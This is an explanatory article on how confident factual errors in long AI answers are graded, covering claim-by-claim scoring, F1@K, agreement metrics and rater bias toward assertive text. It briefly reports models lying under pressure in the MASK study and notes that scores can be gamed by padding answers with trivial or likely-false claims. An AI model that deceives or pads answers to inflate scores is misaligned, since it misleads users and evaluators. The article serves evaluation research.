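# Grading confident factual errors in long-form AI answers

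## What is a confident factual error, and who grades it?

A confident factual error is a false claim stated with no sign of doubt. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make these errors in long answers that may be mostly correct. For example, an answer can include a wrong date or a made-up detail, stated as firmly as everything around it. To measure how often this happens, developers and researchers have graders, who may be people or other models, read the answers and score them.

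The engineer and company in this example are invented. Suppose a user asks a model who Odile Marrack was and gets this reply.

> Odile Marrack was a hydraulic engineer, born in 1894 in Plymouth. She studied at the University of Glasgow and then joined the Tarrant Dock Company, where she designed a self-closing sluice gate. She patented the gate in 1927. She later ran the company's testing laboratory and wrote a handbook on canal locks. She died in 1968.

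The reply makes ten claims, a claim being a statement that someone could check on its own. Two of them are false.

| No. | Claim | The (invented) record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She was a hydraulic engineer | True |
| 2 | Her birth year was 1894 | False: 1889 |
| 3 | Her birthplace was Plymouth | False: Falmouth |
| 4 | She studied at the University of Glasgow | True |
| 5 | She joined the Tarrant Dock Company | True |
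| 6 | She designed a self-closing sluice gate | True |
| 7 | She patented the gate in 1927 | True |
| 8 | She ran the company's testing laboratory | True |
| 9 | She wrote a handbook on canal locks | True |
| 10 | She died in 1968 | True |

Without the right-hand column, nothing in the text reveals the two errors. Plymouth is a port, so it is a plausible home for a dock engineer, and someone born in 1894 could easily hold a patent by 1927. Any fluent reader can see a grammar slip on the page. A user who gets "I don't know who that is" also knows the answer is missing, but one who gets "1894" thinks the question is settled. To find the error, someone has to look outside the text or already know the answer.

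*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make some of these errors because the facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from a large body of text because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and all of them look equally plausible in a sentence. The paper also derives a lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound explains where such errors come from, but it doesn't estimate how many a finished chatbot makes, since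 later training or a web search can change the figure.

### Four faults that go by one name

People call many kinds of fault "hallucination". NIST, the US government's standards institute, prefers "confabulation", which its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) defines as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The profile adds that open-ended requests for long answers are especially likely to produce it. But its definition also covers output that departs from the user's input or contradicts something earlier in the same conversation, and those faults need different checks from factual errors.

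A false claim about the world is the clearest case. Claims 2 and 3 are false regardless of what the user typed or what the model learned. A grader checks them against an outside source.

A claim can also lack support in a document that the user supplied. It is then judged against that document, even if the document is wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the input text dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model answers 1998. The answer is true but unfaithful to the text, so a grader would fail it if checking only against the document and pass it if checking only against outside facts.

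In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose reserving the word "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the supplied text or with the model's training data. For example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 might be asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and answer Tokyo. That is wrong, because Paris had since held the Games, but it fits the training data, so by their definition it isn't a hallucination. They make this distinction because a model can avoid making things up by declining to answer, while an out-of-date model needs new information. For the user, though, the answer is still a confident factual error, because it is wrong and firmly stated. Training data is also hard to use as a standard because outsiders can rarely inspect it. Bang and colleagues built their questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models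 had trained on it.

Answers can also cite invented sources. Suppose the Marrack biography had ended by citing a nonexistent 1974 article in a journal of dock history. The claim attached to it might still be true, but a reference looks like proof, and NIST warns that made-up citations can lead people to trust an answer they should doubt. A grader therefore has to check both whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.

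*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent that the listener accept it. The Marrack case can be explained without either such a belief or such an intent. *Alignment for Honesty*, a 2023 paper, hypothesised that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely making something up than repeating a false belief it had learned. The paper treats this as a working assumption, but it fits the three different dates in Kalai's birthday example well, because a model with a settled false belief would have given the same date each time.

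### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness is a matter of whether an answer matches the world. Honesty is a matter of whether the answer, including how firmly it puts things, matches what the model itself has grounds to believe. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, wrote the core of each down as a rule:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
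- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.

(A system that never states anything passes both, as they point out, so a useful one has to answer questions as well.)

Suppose every text about Marrack in a model's training data repeats the same misprint of her birth year, 1894. A model that writes "1894" is being honest, but it is wrong. Now suppose another model has seen nothing about her birth, picks a year that would suit an engineer of the 1920s, and happens to land on the correct one, 1889. A grader who checks the record would pass that claim. But the model had no grounds for stating it flatly, and might well give a different year on another attempt. Its answer therefore fails on honesty in this sense, even though it isn't a lie, because the model had no belief to contradict.

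Terms such as "truthful" and "honest" vary in meaning between documents. In its published account of the character it wants for its Claude models, Anthropic calls Claude "truthful" when it sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true, which Evans and colleagues call "honest". Anthropic uses a separate word, "calibrated", for conveying neither more nor less confidence than the model has. When a model guesses a birth year, gets it wrong and states it flatly, that is mainly a failure of calibration.

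Ren and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice. They asked a model a factual question several times in neutral terms to establish what it "believed", then put it in a situation that gave it a reason to say something else. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models dated from early 2025 or before, and the scenarios pushed them to deceive, so the numbers don't carry over to a plain question about an obscure engineer. They are still good evidence that a high accuracy score doesn't show that a model is honest.

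Researchers disagree about whether to aim for truthfulness or honesty. Evans and colleagues favour truthfulness as the public standard, because anyone with the facts can check it without a theory of what a machine believes. They also see a loophole in honesty. If training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, a system could satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Ren and colleagues reply, in effect, that belief can be measured well enough. They count a model as believing an answer if it gives that answer consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. This works for one yes-or-no question or one number, but for the Marrack biography a grader would have to question the model repeatedly on each of ten points. A grader who has only the text and a source can judge whether each claim is true and how firmly it is worded, but not what the model believed.

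### Five ways to grade the same answer

The simplest method is for the grader to read the answer and give it an overall rating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for a model to give a response a single score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The Marrack biography might get an 8, but that score wouldn't show whether the grader had noticed the birth year.

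In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees the biography beside another version and picks the better one instead of giving a numerical score. Members of the public do this when they vote between chatbots, and paid raters do it to produce training data. If the other version has the right birth year but reads less smoothly, the choice reflects both accuracy and style, and doesn't show which one decided it.

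A rubric is a list, written in advance, of what a good answer should contain, and the grader ticks off the points the answer meets. Experts in the field often write the list and a model applies it. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks, has 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task. How many errors a rubric catches depends on how its author words the points. "Gives her birth year as 1889" would expose claim 2, while the vaguer "Gives details of her birth" would let it pass.

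Comparing a response with a reference answer works best when one fact settles the question. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of short factual questions, a model compares each response with the stored answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), the advantage of a reference is that it ties grading to truth instead of plausibility. But a reference for a biography would have to cover every detail the model might mention, however minor.

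In the remaining method, the grader splits the answer into claims and looks for evidence on each one. This is the only one of the five methods that requires the grader to check "1894". *Verify with Caution* (2025) examines a version in which an automatic evaluator receives one claim and one document, and returns 1 if the document fully supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Several formulas can combine ten such verdicts into one score.

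People can do all five jobs. They may be crowdworkers, trained annotators or specialists, but they are slow and expensive, so the work is now often done by a model judge, a language model instructed to score another model's answer. Early model judges mostly gave free-form ratings or picked a winning answer, according to *AsymmetryZero* (2026), and the field has since moved towards explicit rubrics because the verdicts depended heavily on how the question was worded.

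The information available to a judge matters at least as much. A blind judge has the answer, and perhaps the question, but no source to check the answer against. When it grades the Marrack biography, it is in the same position as a reader without the right-hand column, apart from anything it learned about her in training. A search judge retrieves evidence before giving a verdict. Human raters also differ in whether they have the time and means to look things up, though even raters with a search engine miss errors.

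### Counting what a grader catches

Suppose three people check the biography claim by claim. Ruth flags the birth year, which is wrong, but misses the error in the birthplace. She also flags the patent year, which is accurate. Sam flags nothing. Tess misses both errors and flags two accurate claims, the patent year and the handbook.

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a grader flags. Ruth caught one of two errors, so her sensitivity is 50%. Specificity is the share of correct claims that a grader leaves unflagged. Ruth left seven of eight unflagged, so her specificity is 87.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

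| Grader | Errors caught | Correct claims left alone | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 of 2 | 7 of 8 | 68.75% | 80% |
| Sam | 0 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 50% | 80% |
| Tess | 0 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 37.5% | 60% |

Sam and Ruth have the same plain accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right), although Sam may not have read the text. Most claims are true, so a grader who approves everything is right most of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem with two real judges, compared on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 broke a rule. The first judge caught 63 of the 83 and raised 133 false alarms. The second caught only 47 and raised 69 false alarms. The second judge has higher plain accuracy than the first (90% against 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (75% against 81%).

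Their case for balanced accuracy rests on a short piece of algebra. Let x be the true share of errors. A grader will report a share y made up of the errors it catches and the correct claims it wrongly flags:

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The reported difference between two models' error rates is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For Ruth that factor is 0.375, so she would report two models whose true error rates are 8 points apart as 3 points apart. For Sam the factor is zero, so every model would get the same reported error rate. Balanced accuracy ranks graders in the same order as this factor, so it suits anyone who wants to compare models.

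Balanced accuracy suits an editor less well. If someone with Ruth's rates checks 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, they will catch 10 errors and raise about 120 false alarms. Their balanced accuracy is still 68.75%, but more than nine in ten of their flags are now wrong.

All of these figures need a record of which claims are false. Without one, researchers often report how much graders agree with each other. Ruth and Tess gave the same verdict on eight of ten claims, so their raw agreement is 80%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since both leave most claims unflagged. Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Each grader flags two claims in ten, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

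Correcting for chance agreement can change the comparison between two graders a good deal. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority of human experts at almost the same rate, on 75.3% and 73.9% of choices, but their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.44 and 0.27.

Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy. The only claim that Ruth and Tess both flag is the patent year, which is correct, and when they both miss the wrong birthplace, that also counts as agreement. Collot and colleagues object more generally that agreement measures consistency with another set of labels, which is the wrong quantity to measure when the truth is known.

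Some of the most encouraging results for model judges measure how often they agree with experts. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts agreed with one another on 81.1% of rubric items, with a mean kappa of 0.62, and model judges agreed with the analysts on 84.8%, with a kappa of 0.69. *PRBench* (2025) reports similar agreement, with a kappa of 0.59 between two experts and about 0.60 between an expert and the better model judges. These results are good reasons to let a model grade answers against a rubric that experts wrote. But they don't show how many factual errors, such as wrong birth years, the experts or the models would have caught, because neither group was scored against a list of known errors.

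## How is a long answer turned into a score?

Two papers shaped most of the claim-by-claim scoring now in use. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scored biographies against Wikipedia. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extended the idea to history questions, everyday chats and other long answers, using evidence from Google Search.

### From text to labelled claims

The grader, usually a language model, first splits the text into individual claims, because whole sentences are too coarse to grade. Min and colleagues found that a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The grader splits the opening sentence of the Marrack biography into three claims: the occupation, which is right, and the year and the town, which are both wrong.

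Each claim then has to make sense on its own. "She died in 1968" is useless as a search query because "she" could be anyone. FActScore left such pronouns in place. Song and colleagues gave their model up to three sentences before the one it was splitting and one after, so that it could replace the pronoun with a name and write "Odile Marrack died in 1968".

The grader also drops anything that can't be checked against evidence, such as advice, opinions and fiction. SAFE, an earlier grader that used search, kept nearly everything, including "My grandpa assembled a TV". Song and colleagues kept only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. Their extractor found 0.03 such claims per sentence in short stories and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books. Three raters compared the two methods' lists of claims and preferred the new method's list in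 334 of 360 judgements.

Min and colleagues then had people label each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues started with "supported", "contradicted" and "inconclusive", but merged the last two into "unsupported" because contradictions were rare. Of 320 claims that people checked against search results, 55% were supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Most "unsupported" claims had therefore not been shown to be false, and some may well have been true. Subtracting a VeriScore precision figure from 100% to get an error rate will overstate the number of false claims.

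Some newer scorers distinguish unproven claims from false ones. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial AI agents from NashNova Research, checks whether the agent's own record of searches and calculations supports each claim, and whether outside evidence confirms or refutes it. A claim counts as a hallucination only if the record doesn't support it and outside evidence refutes it. If the test had flagged every claim that the record didn't support, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would have been true.

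Finally, the grader combines the labels. FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports, averaged over all the answers a model gives, excluding refusals. In 2023 InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. The remainder includes both unsupported and irrelevant claims, so it isn't a pure error rate. About 32% of ChatGPT's claims lacked support and about 10% were irrelevant.

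This process is slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that, for a typical 14-sentence answer, VeriScore checks 23 claims, makes roughly 60 calls to models and search engines, and takes 100 seconds. Researchers still use VeriScore, but with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses it as the main measure and runs it with GPT-5.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

Precision is the share of claims that are supported. The Marrack biography has a precision of 8/10, or 80%. But a model could get 100% by replying only "She was a hydraulic engineer." Min and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and left it for later work.

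The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, meaning the share of the wanted facts that the answer contains. For an open question, nobody has a complete list of wanted facts. *Long-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SAFE, replaced the list with a number, K, which stands for how many facts a user would like. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the formulas in their usual form. If an answer makes N claims and S of them are supported:

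- Precision: P = S / N
- Recall up to K facts: R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S is zero

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a low value for either one lowers the score.

| Answer | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall up to 64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 40 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Longer | 60 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

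The longer answer wins easily despite having four times as many errors. When S is no larger than K, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (N + K), which shows why. A wrong claim only adds one to N, and this barely changes the longer answer's denominator of 132. The longer answer could contain 34 wrong claims and still win, while with 35 the two would tie.

Below K, the same formula means that adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. That threshold is 38% for the shorter answer, so a model trying to maximise this score should add some claims that are more likely to be false than true.

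There is a reasonable case for the longer answer. It contains 20 more true facts, and 77% of its extra claims are right. A journalist who is looking for leads and will check each one before using it would probably prefer it. The score also has to reward coverage, because otherwise the best strategy would be to say almost nothing.

But most readers don't check every claim, and nothing marks the eight false ones. F1@K is a fair measure of how much correct information an answer gives a reader who will verify it. It is a poor measure of confident factual errors because a model can offset them by adding more correct claims.

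The choice of K can also change which answer scores higher. In the example, the shorter answer does if K is 43 or lower. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per answer across all the models they compared, which gave 11 for everyday chats and 32 for one set of factual questions. Adding a few wordy models to the comparison would raise K and could reorder the rest. They acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. On their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and an older version 56.0, which they attribute to the newer one writing about 9 sentences per answer and the older one 16. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of *supported* claims instead, so two papers can both report a VeriScore F1 but define K differently.

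*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and drops it, reporting precision and the number of supported claims separately. That seems better, because readers can decide what 20 extra facts are worth. K causes less trouble when the user has supplied the facts to include. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) studies such tasks and sets K to the number of facts supplied.

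### The average and the strict rule

FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that a reference source supports. A stricter rule fails the whole answer if any claim is false. As an editor corrects the false claims in the Marrack biography, its FActScore rises with each correction, but it fails the stricter rule until all of them are corrected.

| Version | Averaging rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
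| Original, two errors | 80% | Fail |
| Birth year corrected | 90% | Fail |
| Birthplace corrected too | 100% | Pass |

Min and colleagues rejected the strict rule because it discards information. In their example, it gives zero both to an answer with two-thirds of its claims supported and to one with a tenth supported. The averaging rule suits comparisons between models that all make mistakes. It also estimates the chance that a randomly chosen claim in the answer is wrong. The strict rule suits someone who wants to publish the biography without checking it, because the wrong birth year would be published along with the eight correct claims.

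An overall rating can hide errors in individual sections of an answer. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that most of the longer answers with the top accuracy rating had at least one section that reviewers marked as containing an error.

A short derivation connects the two rules. Let p be the claim-level error rate. The chance that one claim is right is 1 − p. If errors are independent, meaning that one false claim makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n claims are right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The response-level error rate, the share of answers with at least one false claim, is whatever remains:

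response-level error rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Claim-level error rate | 10 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

On these assumptions, a model that gets 98% of its claims right will make at least one error in almost two-thirds of its 50-claim answers. To keep 90% of its 100-claim answers free of errors, it could get only about one claim in 950 wrong.

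*AgenticFinBench* shows the same divergence in real answers. As responses contained more claims, the share of responses with at least one unconfirmed claim (refuted or unverified) rose from 43% to 81%, while the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. The two measures also ranked the systems differently. A developer can truthfully report either figure for the same model, but the two figures give very different impressions.

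The evidence is against the convenient assumption that errors in an answer are independent of each other. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that claims were more likely to be unsupported when they followed an unsupported claim than when they followed a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in the one with 8 billion parameters.

The same number of errors affects fewer answers when the errors cluster. If 100 answers of ten claims each contained 100 errors in total, independent errors would affect about 65 answers, while errors that always came in groups of four would affect only 25. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small study of questions about supplied documents, 12 of 40 answers contained a total of about 31 hallucinations. Scattered at random, 31 errors would have affected about 22 of the 40. Some of that gap comes from differences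 between the three tools in the study, but such differences also cause a formula with a single error rate p to overstate the share of bad answers.

The error rate can also rise over the course of an answer. Min and colleagues found that later claims were less accurate in all three systems they tested. On one set of factual questions, Chakrabarti estimated that claims from Qwen3-32B had an 11% chance of being unsupported at the start of an answer and about a 28% chance by the end. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) suggests three possible causes: early errors lead to later ones, long texts are harder to keep consistent, or the model runs out of facts it knows well and uses ones it knows less well. An error rate measured on ten-claim answers therefore shouldn't be used in the formula with n = 100, because the additional claims are likely to be less accurate than the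 first ten.

### Weighting claims by importance and harm

FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so an error in the main point of an answer lowers the score no more than an error in an aside. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much this matters. They took answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o falsify the most important fact in each, with as few other changes as possible. In an answer about Geronimo's tribe, for example, "Apache" became "Sioux". They then had a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and scored the vital ones separately.

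| Questions | Measure | Original answers | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | FActScore | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| One right answer | Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| One right answer | Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 89.5% |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended | Precision on vital claims | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Open-ended | Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 52.7% | 73.8% |

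FActScore fell by only about five or six points when the central fact was wrong. Applying the strict rule to vital claims alone was far more sensitive to the error, at least for questions with one right answer, but it also failed about half of the unaltered answers. Some of those must have contained real errors, so this isn't a false-alarm rate. Still, the rule fails too many ordinary answers to be of much use for picking out the worst ones.

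Weighting helps less with biographies. Wanner and colleagues point out that it's unclear whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. Their model labelled about 11 claims per answer as vital on open-ended questions, compared with about four on questions with one right answer. They leave open where numerical weights should come from.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) proposes having several strong models answer the same question and giving each claim more weight the more of them mention it. This is easy to automate, but it gives the least weight to obscure details, which are often the ones that models get wrong.

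Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, apply weights to recall. They collect documents on the question and have a model extract a list of reference facts, which does away with K as a guess at how many facts an answer should contain. A model judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The two ratings combine into a weight:

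importance = α × (relevance − 1) / 4 + β × (salience − 1) / 4

Here α and β set the balance between the two ratings, and both are 1 in the main version. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts. Four facts about Marrack, with invented ratings, might look like this.

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | In the answer? |
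|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic engineer | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Designed a self-closing sluice gate | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | Yes |
| Birth year 1889 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | No, it gives 1894 |
| Birthplace Falmouth | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | No, it gives Plymouth |

Plain recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%, while weighted recall is 3.75 / 5.75, or 65%. Weighting makes the biography look better because both of its errors are in minor facts. This is reasonable for judging whether an answer covers the essentials, but it makes wrong details even harder to catch.

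Jafari and colleagues tested six older or smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, and found that the models covered the most important facts better than they covered the full list. They also conclude that models do better on precision than on recall, which holds for two of their three question sets. On the third, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

Their precision figures also need careful interpretation. On biographies they range from 6% to 14%, far below the 58% that Min and colleagues reported for ChatGPT in 2023 on the same kind of task. The retrieved passages probably didn't cover most of what the answers said, since "not supported" was the most common label throughout. That is a likelier explanation for the gap than models having become so much worse. The evidence directly contradicted fewer claims. These contradictions were most frequent in biographies,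 where the researchers give a wrong birth year as a typical case. The contradiction rate is more informative about confident factual errors than the precision figures are.

Importance to the question is different from harm to the user. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorted 59 confirmed errors by type. Wrong numerical thresholds made up 42%, while invented attributions, described in the paper as the most dangerous type clinically, made up only 10%. Less dangerous errors would therefore dominate a plain count.

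*AgenticFinBench* uses a 100-point scale and deducts 3 points for a minor error, 12 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A critical error also caps the score at 60. Severity depends on what the user asked. A wrong birth year for Marrack would probably be minor in an answer about her inventions, but it would be critical if the user asked how old she was when she patented the gate, because the calculation would be wrong. Claims that repeat one underlying mistake incur a single penalty. Adding the fact-check to a score based only on rubrics lowered the leading system's score by 7.58 points and dropped it to fourth place.

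### Bad splits, padding and misleading order

All of these scores depend on how the grader splits the text, and there is no single correct way to split it. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) ran three splitters on two sets of long answers. On the harder set, 200 answers by GPT-4, RefChecker produced 5,198 claims, VeriScore produced 10,686, and their own tool, TriQua, produced 15,216 units. If those answers contained 500 false details, each in a separate claim or unit, the error rate would be 9.6% with RefChecker, 4.7% with VeriScore and 3.3% with TriQua.

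Splitting an answer too finely produces claims that overlap or add no information. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one sentence about a museum on Saint Helena into four claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". If the claims are too broad, errors go undetected. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a checker often accepted a claim with several parts after finding evidence for only some of them.

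Coarse claims can also make the penalty for an error too large. Suppose Marrack had really patented her gate in 1928. VeriScore would treat "She patented the gate in 1927" as one claim and mark the whole claim unsupported, although she did patent the gate. TriQua stores the core fact and the date as separate units, so the sentence would score one out of two. It also merges repeated units so that none counts twice.

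On 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already scored, TriQua's scores were off by 0.082 on average and VeriScore's by 0.090, with the same model running both. The gain is small, even though biographies are the kind of text that suits the method best. Liu and colleagues add that checking every component can make the grader too strict. For short claims that came with their evidence, a model that judged each claim as a whole did slightly better than any of the methods that split claims into parts.

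A splitter can even correct an error before anyone checks it. If an answer gives the wrong birth year for Marrack, the splitter might write the correct year, 1889, in the claim, and the answer would pass. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, changed a year in each of 176 biographies of well-known people and had a small Qwen model split them. When the instructions told the model to correct mistakes, 4.3% of all its claims contradicted the text in this way. When the instructions didn't ask for corrections, the figure was 0.2% to 0.5%, and most of the cases under the two most ordinary prompts were other kinds of splitting error. The fix is to tell the splitter to use only the passage, or at least to avoid asking it for corrections.

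A good model usually splits an answer into claims without changing its meaning. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that didn't make sense on their own. The larger problem is that different splitters produce different numbers of claims, so scores from different pipelines aren't comparable.

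Under the averaging rule, a model can raise its score by padding an answer with trivial claims. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets perfect precision. Ten such claims added to the Marrack biography would raise its precision from 80% to 90% without fixing either error. F1@K doesn't prevent this, because each padded claim also counts towards K. Padding doesn't help under the strict rule, because the two errors still fail the answer. *Core* proposes scoring only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. This filter removes the simplest padding, but a model can still add true, specific but unimportant facts.

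Filtering individual claims doesn't help when every claim is true but the answer as a whole is misleading. Suppose Marrack joined the Tarrant Dock Company, designed the gate there and then patented it. A biography could say that she designed a gate, patented it and joined the company. Each claim would pass, but the order would suggest that she arrived with a finished invention, which might matter a good deal in a dispute over who owned the patent.

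Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test called MontageLie in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes and had GPT-4o mini retell the events in the wrong order, without changing the events. They measured graders by AUC-ROC, the probability that a grader scores a random true summary above a random misleading one, so guessing earns 50%. FActScore got 50.45%. The best existing grader, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text at once, got 64.23%.

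DoveScore separates events from descriptions and checks the order of the events as well as the truth of each claim. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs that appear in the wrong order. In the Marrack example, moving "joined the company" from first to last reverses two of the three pairs, so the order score is 1/3. DoveScore multiplies the share of correct events by the order score, then averages the result with the share of correct descriptions, weighting each part by its number of claims. With three correct events and one correct description, the biography would score 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, while FActScore would give it 100%.

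DoveScore reached 65.25% on the test, much higher than FActScore but only one point higher than the same model scored by reading the whole text. On the subtlest rearrangements, it did slightly worse than the best whole-text grader. A stronger model might well be better at grading whole texts, but it would help FActScore little, because FActScore checks each claim separately, regardless of order.

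## Why do human raters miss wrong details, and what helps them?

A claim-by-claim score depends on the accuracy of its labels, many of which come from people. If a rater marks "born in 1894" as correct in the Marrack biography, no scoring formula can recover the error. Raters miss some errors because checking takes effort, but the tone of an answer also matters.

### Raters find fewer errors in confident text

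In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran two experiments with crowdworkers. The first looked at what goes into an overall quality score, using 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four models of the time. One group of raters scored the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Another group checked each text for ten faults: harmful content, bad grammar, repetition, irrelevance, bad formatting, refusing a reasonable request, offering things a chatbot can't do, self-contradiction, misrepresenting what the user had written, and false statements.

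The researchers then predicted the overall score from the ten faults using Lasso, a regression method that sets the weight of unhelpful predictors to zero. Six of the faults lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements had a much smaller weight. Raters also agreed less about false statements than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a chance-corrected measure), probably because false statements take more work to find.

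A low weight could mean that raters forgive false statements or that they don't notice them. In a check on the raters' attention, some of the texts were answers to a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less accurate. Raters correctly marked these texts down for relevance but also reported more factual errors in them, apparently because a poor general impression affected their judgement of the facts. If so, a good impression could make raters report too few errors.

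The second experiment tested whether an assertive tone gives raters a better impression of a text. The researchers added a hidden instruction to the prompt, telling the model to write cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in technical language. They also included texts written without such an instruction, for a total of 1,500. Separate groups of raters scored the quality, marked the faults and rated the tone. The researchers also checked 300 of the texts to estimate how many actually contained errors.

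The table shows the share of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals. The last column is the crowd's figure divided by the researchers' figure. It is the largest share of the faulty texts that the crowd could have caught, assuming all its flags were right and the 300 texts were typical.

| Instruction to the model | Flagged by the crowd | Flagged by the researchers | Most the crowd could have caught |
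|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Raters flagged the fewest errors in the assertive texts, although the researchers found slightly more there than in the ordinary ones. Raters also flagged statements that misrepresented the user's own text in only 2.6% of the assertive texts, while the researchers flagged them in 19.3%. Spotting these errors doesn't require a search engine, because the user's text is on the same page.

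The researchers' figures are rough. If they spread their 300 checks evenly, each row is based on about 60 texts, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three texts. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains their lower error rate. But the 22-point gap between the crowd and the researchers on assertive texts is far too large to be due to chance.

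Some of the gap comes from how the researchers combined votes. They took the most common verdict of about four raters, so an error that only one rater spotted didn't count. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they did their own checks, and they accept that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. Neither point explains why the gap is widest for assertive texts, unless the researchers checked those more harshly.

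Raters also gave assertive texts better overall scores. The correlation between rated assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68, and the correlation between complexity and rated quality was 0.53. Neither correlation shows the direction of influence, since good texts may sound more confident. But a developer who trains a model on such scores could be rewarding tone along with quality.

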